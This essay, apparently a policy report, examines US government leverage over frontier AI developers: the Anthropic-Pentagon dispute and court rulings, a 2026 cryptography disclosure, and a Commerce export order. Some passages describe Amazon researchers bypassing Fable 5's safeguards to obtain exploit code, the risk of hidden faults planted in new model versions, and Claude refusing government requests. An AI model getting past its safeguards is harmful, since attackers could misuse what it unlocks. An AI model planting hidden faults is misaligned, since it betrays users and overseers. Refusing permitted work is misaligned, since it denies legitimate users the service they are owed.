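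The companies need the government's knowledge in a few areas. The Energy Department worked with Anthropic to test whether models could provide dangerous information about nuclear weapons. A company can ask its model how to build a bomb, but only people with access to nuclear secrets can reliably tell whether the instructions would work.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. A deadline in the NSA's transition plan was less than a month away (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the urgency came from AI companies, which had privately told the government about weaknesses in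 cryptography that people were still using.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a few lines of code would not fix them. The companies said they had "promptly" told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

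The government's first messages were confusing. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a notice on the same day that it and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true, since an attack may be serious in principle but difficult to carry out. But Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Officials, Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated their statements on 5 December to calm people.

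The government depended on the companies to tell it about the weaknesses. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called their cooperation essential and linked it to their voluntary commitments in the September accord. Outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses, because they are keeping the dates secret.

The companies needed the government too, because they cannot require a military network to change its encryption. The NSA can set requirements for national security systems, and its call also gave other organisations a reason to take the problem seriously. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the call.

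This cooperation is weak evidence of leverage, because Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same cryptography as everyone else and so wanted other organisations to fix it quickly. A harder case would be a company wanting to publish a weakness that the NSA wanted to keep secret, since the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

### The grand bargain and its critics

Buchanan and Collins propose a "grand bargain". The government would make it easier to build power plants and data centres, let in more foreign talent and help protect the companies from spies. The companies would pay for the energy build-out, help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use their models, and explain the technology to officials. The two sides would do more safety testing together. Buchanan and Collins admit that such bargains often work better as slogans than as policy, and expect the two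 sides to renegotiate constantly.

The federal government depends on others to deliver much of its side of a deal. A governor, a town council or a utility can still delay a data centre after Washington has approved it. The two sides' promises would also last for different lengths of time, since a power line remains useful for decades but a company can stop cooperating with the Pentagon in a day. Officials could release land or permits in stages, as a company meets its commitments, to reduce the risk that it stops cooperating once it has what it needs.

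A closer partnership could also let the companies capture the state, so that officials serve the industry they are supposed to supervise. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) warn that a government with only a few suppliers may have to accept their prices and political preferences. Their example is Elon Musk, who withheld Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack in 2022. They also reject the argument that, to beat China, America must rely on a few leading companies and avoid restraining them.

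The railroads, which Buchanan and Collins offer as a model, support this worry. Public land grants helped build them, but the government took decades to gain effective control over their prices. A new bargain with the AI companies could include stronger rules from the start, though the companies would have less reason to sign it.

The AI industry also spends heavily on politics:

- Leading the Future, a political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, raised $125 million in 2025. It favours light national rules and has campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law.
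- Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million between them to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump.
- Meta created its own political groups, mainly to influence state elections.
- Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

Money on this scale probably buys access, but the industry does not always win, and its companies often disagree with each other. Much of the industry wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, but Anthropic opposed it, and in July 2025 the Senate voted against it 99 to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the moratorium's supporters part of what they wanted. It is hard to tell how much lobbying contributed to the order, since many of Trump's officials already wanted fewer rules.

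### Could the government build its own frontier models?

The government already runs some of the world's fastest scientific computers, but its AI programmes are small by industry standards and depend heavily on companies. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), for example, gives academic researchers computing, data and software. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, roughly what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to invest every day and a half in 2026. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began a pilot in January 2024 without that budget. Nvidia pledged technology worth $30 million, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. In 2025 NSF offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run a permanent version.

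Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the pilot is not truly public, because it relies on the dominant firms for computing power. They make the same complaint about a 2024 Energy Department plan called FASST, for which the Biden administration requested $455 million.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, has similar aims but is larger. It is supposed to connect the computers, data and roughly 40,000 staff of the Energy Department and its 17 national laboratories, and use AI to speed up research. Trump's order provided no new money. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million of investments, and the $5 billion that the White House promised in July 2026 comes from existing budgets. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were among the 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part.

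In October 2025 the Energy Department announced its largest AI computer, Solstice, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Oracle and Nvidia would build it with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, Solstice would equal about 1.5% of the world's AI computing capacity by Stanford HAI's 2026 count. In a similar $1 billion deal at Oak Ridge, the department and its partners, led by the chip company AMD, would share the computing power.

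The government could still train a competent model on Solstice if it gave a team several months on the machine. At 40% of its maximum speed, Solstice could do the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, in about three days. But scientists want the same computer for other work, and a competitive model also needs specialised data, repeated experiments and people who know how to train it.

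Public money already supports some new models. In August 2025 NSF agreed to give $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, to build open models for science. These models could be useful to universities and agencies, but $152 million over five years is too little to keep a developer at the frontier.

Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the government own data centres, organise public data, develop models and hire the staff to run all of this alongside private industry. It would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities. For example, it could stop cloud providers from favouring their own models over a rival's. They believe public models would give the government independence, force contractors to offer better terms and let safety researchers inspect a frontier system fully.

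Lockwood thinks this plan fails mainly because of staffing. Good AI researchers would have to accept slow decisions and lower pay, and the government might have to pay them more than the president's $400,000 salary to compete with industry. He also asks what would happen to an expensive public data centre when Congress failed to pass a budget. During the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons put about 1,400 federal employees on unpaid leave, though most staff at its contractor-run laboratories kept working.

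Lockwood also points out that the national laboratories have worked with computer companies for decades, and that governments can help develop the open-source software the whole industry uses. He sees no need for the state to own every layer. In separate notes, he suggests that the state should concentrate on AI for science and on trustworthiness, safety and security.

He is less convincing about the risks of dependence. He asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product over a political or policy disagreement. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 comes close, although the government ended the relationship. The government might not keep up with the frontier, but a weaker model of its own could still handle routine classified work, so agencies would have less to lose in a dispute with a supplier. They would still need the best private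 models for tasks such as finding software flaws before an enemy does.

Congress could exempt a government AI laboratory from normal salary limits and fund it for several years at a time. The United States could afford this, since its annual defence budget is close to $1 trillion, but a new laboratory would take years to reach the frontier, if it ever did.

### Threats that hurt the government too

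A threat gives the government leverage only if the company believes officials might carry it out. Suppose officials threatened to block electric power for every frontier developer until the whole industry accepted a new condition. The companies would suffer badly, but the armed forces would get worse models and Chinese developers could catch up. The companies know this, so they would probably expect officials to back down.

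Other countries can also make it harder for the US government to use its leverage over companies. China responded to American trade measures in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic and military products. Chip controls then became harder for the United States to maintain, whatever their effect on Nvidia.

Officials can threaten a single developer more credibly than the whole industry, because its rivals can take over much of its work. The Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. Such threats are less credible if the targeted company has a much better model than anyone else, or if its rivals refuse the same demand. Officials can also withhold a new favour more easily than they can take away something the government uses. Refusing a lease on unused federal land does them little harm, for instance,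 while cutting off a data centre that runs military software could disrupt their own operations.

The companies would also hurt themselves by carrying out their threats. A developer can refuse to work with the government, but it would lose revenue and might prompt new laws, and it cannot easily move its data centres to another country. If Anthropic or OpenAI had kept quiet about the weaknesses in cryptography, there would have been less time to protect banks, government networks and the company's own systems.

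## How much leverage does the government have as a customer?

The Pentagon is a small customer for most frontier AI developers. When it threatened in February 2026 to stop buying from Anthropic, the company refused to drop its last two limits on military use. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also endangered its sales to defence contractors. Anthropic kept its limits, and its revenue more than tripled within a few months. But the Pentagon quickly found rivals that would accept its terms. In September an appeals court upheld one version of the supply chain risk label, so the next company that refuses will face a greater threat.

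### What the contracts were worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same cap. If the office had spent the full amount evenly over two years, each company would have received $100 million a year.

Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its current sales projected over a full year, was roughly $14 billion in February 2026, according to Particle News. The agreement could therefore bring in at most about 0.7% of its revenue. By early June, annualised revenue had reached $47 billion and that share had fallen to about 0.2%. OpenAI passed $20 billion in annualised revenue during 2025, so its award was worth at most 0.5%. Google's parent company took in more than $400 billion that year, so the money would have made little difference to it. xAI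 earned far less than the other three and had more to gain. In 1962, chip makers sold all their integrated circuits to the government and could not have given up its business so easily.

The cap understates the government's importance as a customer. Defence contractors also build products with Claude, and other agencies buy it. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August 2025 Anthropic announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Approvals like these probably reassure banks and other cautious private customers.

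### The argument over two limits

Anthropic sold Claude to the military under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than its commercial one. By January 2026, the policy allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify and attack a target without a human decision.

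These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if officials had ignored the policy. It also could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Separately, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and this training later became important in court.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

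The Pentagon's main argument was that Congress, the courts and the president already set limits on what the armed forces may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits takes part of that decision away from people whom voters can remove. Hegseth called this a "veto power" over military operations. A commander also cannot rely on a tool when planning a mission if its maker might object halfway through.

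Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the deadline that the company had no objection to that use.

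Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic knew this from training and testing the model. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up. An agency can legally buy some records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of them into detailed profiles. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it could not accept the two limits.

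Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that the Pentagon must obey the law, so they disagreed only about uses that are legal or might become legal. For example, Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. Anthropic wanted a promise that would still apply if it did.

The Pentagon's argument is strongest against requiring the military to phone the company for exceptions, which would be unworkable in combat. Anthropic is more convincing on reliability, since a manufacturer often knows better than its customer how a product fails. Neither argument settles whether a company may refuse to sell on the customer's terms, but ordinary contract law lets either side decline the deal.

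### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. xAI had just accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work. OpenAI accepted similar wording in its 27 February deal, but said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared engineers involved. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added clearer wording on the surveillance of Americans.

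As OpenAI described them, its limits relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, which made them easier for the Pentagon to accept. In an internal message, Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone in a statement from Anthropic on 5 March. The statement also noted that OpenAI had later described its deal announcement as confusing.

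Google reportedly agreed in April to let the government use its AI in classified work for any lawful purpose. Its contract reportedly discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gives Google no right to block lawful operations. All three companies accepted the principle of any lawful use, which Anthropic had rejected, though OpenAI and Google obtained some language about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

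It is hard to tell how much the threats against Anthropic influenced xAI, OpenAI and Google. xAI agreed before the Pentagon punished anyone, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to want its rival's place. Google signed after seeing what happened to Anthropic, but it might have signed anyway.

### From the ultimatum to the label

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

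Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the government had never publicly applied such a label to an American company.

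The paperwork followed Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on Monday 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and told him "I think we are very close here". By 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

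Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin heard one case in the federal district court in San Francisco. The other designation was made under a 2018 law, and challenges under that law go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the older law while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), refused to suspend the second designation before deciding whether it was legal. The judges thought a financial loss for one company was a lesser harm than having judges manage the supply of AI to the armed forces while the United States was fighting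 Iran.

Anthropic was therefore no longer a supply chain risk under one law but remained one under the other. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that on 3 September, a week after Lin's final ruling for Anthropic, Michael said the company was still a designated risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry. That was true under the 2018 law, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

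### Why the courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010 | Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The broadest conduct listed | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
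| Other actions under review | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | None |
| First decision | Suspended the government's actions, 26 March | Left the designation in force, 8 April |
| Final decision | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Congress wrote the older one out of concern that foreign suppliers could hide malicious code in military systems. Lin concluded that its definition covers secret sabotage by an adversary, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of that definition, according to Bot Mutiny, but thought the 2018 law was broader.

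Under the 2018 law, a risk exists if someone may manipulate a product to "deny" its function. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, September 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that this does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and a refusal denies the user a function. The court noted that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once.

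Lin gave a different account of one such case, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The incident is fair evidence that built-in safeguards can hinder government users, but weak evidence about whether Anthropic would interfere with the special version it made for the military.

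The Pentagon also changed its account of the danger. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once it was installed, and the Pentagon did not dispute this in Lin's court. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic could secretly build a fault into the next version.

Lin found this unpersuasive because the Pentagon tests each version before installing it and many other suppliers could do the same. The appeals court majority gave it more weight, reasoning that the Pentagon will always need newer models and cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber".

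The majority is right that the Pentagon depends on a developer's good faith each time it installs a new model, because nobody can yet test a large model thoroughly enough to rule out a hidden fault. But the same is true of OpenAI's and Google's models, and a company willing to plant a hidden fault could do so even after signing the "all lawful uses" clause. The government came close to conceding this in San Francisco when it said its concern would remain whatever rights the contract gave it.

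Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought "manipulate" should be read like the words around it in the law, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, the law covers deception and does not reach a contractor that openly enforces a restriction. The majority's definition fits the phrase "any person" more naturally, but it means every frontier developer could qualify as a risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The choice of which ones to punish would then lie mostly with the secretary.

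The law requires the secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The older law has a similar requirement, and Lin found that Hegseth had stated this conclusion with no sign that he had considered alternatives. The D.C. Circuit accepted that he could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

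### Speech and fair notice

Both courts also had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. Lin found strong evidence that it had. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and ideology. The government had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, although the two limits had been in its contracts for two years.

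The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The timing somewhat supports this view, since Amodei had argued for AI regulation for years without losing any contracts. The refusal alone probably explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but it explains much less well why Trump extended the ban to agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth told contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. Those wider actions were part of Lin's case but not the D.C. Circuit's, which is another reason the results differed.

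The judges also disagreed about whether the procedure was fair. Anthropic learned the reasons for its designation only after suing. The 2018 law normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but lets the secretary delay both in urgent cases. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, and Hegseth rejected Anthropic's reply on 3 June. The majority held that this chance to respond after the designation was enough. Lin saw no urgency, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude.

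Lin ruled only partly for Anthropic. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. She also repeated that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Even a complete victory would therefore not restore Anthropic's military contracts.

### The appeals

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less protection than an alleged foreign terrorist organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The comparison is to earlier cases in which the same court required officials to warn such groups before listing them, unless the officials could show a particular reason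 for secrecy or speed.

The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel decisions that favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are not many to predict from, but they show that the full court is willing to correct its panels. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

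The San Francisco case could continue too. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government would probably also appeal her final ruling. In the meantime, the label under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of Pentagon work, but other agencies may use Claude.

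### How a label reaches other customers

Losing a government contract deprives a company of that revenue, but if the government labels the company a risk, the company can also lose customers that have never dealt with the government directly.

Defence contractors are likely to leave first. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon bar a supplier from subcontracts on Pentagon work as well as from direct contracts. Suppose a contractor sells the Army a logistics program that uses Claude to read documents. It would have to replace Claude in the Army's version but could keep it in the version it sells to a supermarket. But maintaining two versions costs money, so the contractor may drop Claude from both, as many companies did with strong encryption in the 1990s.

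Hegseth's announcement went much further than this. Read literally, it would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude in its marketing department. The government later admitted that no law authorised such a ban. But Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that kept using Claude, and a contractor would find that hard to prove.

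Customers responded before any court could rule on which parts were legal. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. Law firms advised defence contractors to review their relationships with the company. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to the Pentagon.

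Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures stayed in force, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the most it could have earned from the 2025 agreement. The company had a reason to give a high estimate in a lawsuit, and Amodei had said publicly in March that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. Both statements could be accurate, since a few large contractors and cloud partners may bring in far more revenue than thousands of small customers.

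CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the September ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce contractors. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so its objection is unsurprising. But Henderson also worried that if the company that replaced Anthropic later objected to a demand, the secretary could threaten it with the same label.

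The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for having some power over subcontractors. If it could cancel only its own contracts, Claude might remain in products that other companies sell to it. Lin pointed out that the ordinary rules for excluding a contractor also restrict subcontracts, but those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might cover some uses of Claude. A narrow ban on Claude in Pentagon systems would have closed this gap without calling Anthropic an adversary or telling its other customers to leave.

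### What the dispute cost each side

By April the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude, according to the D.C. Circuit. The Treasury, the State Department and several other civilian agencies had cut the company off within days of Trump's order. But Lin's injunction suspended the order a month later. Anthropic also spent months in court and had to reassure customers and investors.

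Anthropic did not change its policy on the two disputed uses. It had offered to drop its other restrictions before the threats, so the Pentagon got more from ordinary bargaining than from threatening the company. Michael's "very close" email suggests that further concessions were possible in early March, but it is unclear which side was making them. Lin thought the government might have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic.

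Refusing may have helped Anthropic's business. The D.C. Circuit cited a message in which Amodei told staff that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that Claude had reached second place in the app store. A funding round in May valued the company at about $965 billion. In June, Fortune (2026) still listed the government's hostility as a risk for investors, especially after the Commerce Department's export order that month. But Anthropic went public on 19 November with the label still in force and ended its first trading day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

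This growth does not prove that the label was harmless. Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures after only four weeks, so she gave little weight to later revenue figures. Demand for AI was also rising quickly, and Anthropic released Mythos to selected users in April. The company might have grown even faster without the dispute. Still, its success shows that a developer with enough private customers can withstand losing the Pentagon's business.

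The disruption to the Pentagon is harder to express in dollars. It gave itself about six months to remove a model that its secretary had just praised, and for part of that time it was at war. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the handover, which suggests that officials knew they could not immediately do without its model. Anthropic promised to keep supplying its models in the meantime. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company told the court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring up to six more months of Claude while banning its contractors from using it.

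Contractors bore part of the cost of the change. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and the work of redesigning products for the government. The Pentagon may eventually pay some of these costs through higher prices.

The government also could not do without Anthropic's newest work. Lin's ruling cites news reports from April that the NSA and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. If the reports were right, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was adopting the model while the rest of the department was removing Anthropic as a danger to national security.

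The Pentagon still gained by showing other suppliers that it would accept serious disruption to enforce its terms, and it had replacements on terms it liked. Competition between developers gave it more bargaining power than its small AI budget would suggest. It would have had much less if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits. A smaller AI company that sells mainly to defence contractors would be in a much weaker position than Anthropic, because the same label could cut it off from most of its customers.

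## Can the government stop a developer from releasing a model?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. The order affected private customers abroad, whom the Pentagon could not cut off by ending its own use of Claude. Officials can therefore stop a release very quickly when the developer controls all access to the model. It is much less clear that the law lets them, because the order lasted only 18 days and no court ruled on it.

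### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified security flaws in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company first, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials on 12 June, though he reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general.

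The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon, and the company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave either model to a foreign person without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule applied everywhere, including inside the United States, so it covered some of Anthropic's own staff. It did not restrict American users, but Anthropic cut them off too because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in.

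The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had received no detailed concerns before the order. Both accounts could be true if officials made the request the same day and gave few details. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If so, the order got Fable withdrawn after requests had failed.

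Access came back in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for all foreign persons | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Exempted listed organisations and certain foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Still off | Cleared for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 30 June | Ended the licence requirement for both models | Still off | Back for a set of US organisations |
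| 1 July | None | Back worldwide | Still limited to selected organisations |

The 26 June letter exempted the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included federal agencies, so the order had apparently cut off parts of the government.

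On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other American and foreign partners should get Mythos 5. The government therefore still had influence over access to that model after its order ended.

Anthropic made other concessions. It trained a new safety filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this built on nearly two years of work with federal testers, so the order was not the only cause.

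### The security case and its critics

In his letter, Lutnick gave a reason only in broad terms. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by the Miami Herald.

Anthropic's own description of its technology supports the worry. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept Fable's users from the same abilities. An official who heard on a Friday that a major technology company had bypassed those safeguards could not have known how much more the method might unlock. Switching a model off for a few days is also easier to undo than a successful attack on a hospital or a power company.

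Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing special. When it tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, several less capable ones also found them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic called the behaviour routine defensive work that Fable's safeguards blocked only out of caution. It also said that nobody had found a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

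These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about what a determined intelligence service could have done with Fable. Anthropic also ran the tests itself. But the company thinks no developer can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that this is widely agreed. If one narrow bypass were enough reason to withdraw a model, hardly any model could stay on sale.

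People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved its launch only days earlier, and a person close to Anthropic gave Reuters a similar account. The order may still have been reasonable, because Amazon's report was new evidence. But the reported approval is harder to reconcile with what Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought both the original and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

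More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do, and the order took the models away from them. Toner made a similar point about allied governments, which lost access just when they were supposed to be using the models to protect their own systems. The European Commission, for example, had only recently received access to Anthropic's latest models.

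Some critics suspected the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by celebrating the order online, and OpenAI received no such letter although its models had shown comparable abilities. The administration said the matters were unrelated, and two weeks later it held back an OpenAI model too, which gives that denial some support.

### The powers in the letter

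The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chip-making equipment from particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic, however, applied to every foreign person in the world.

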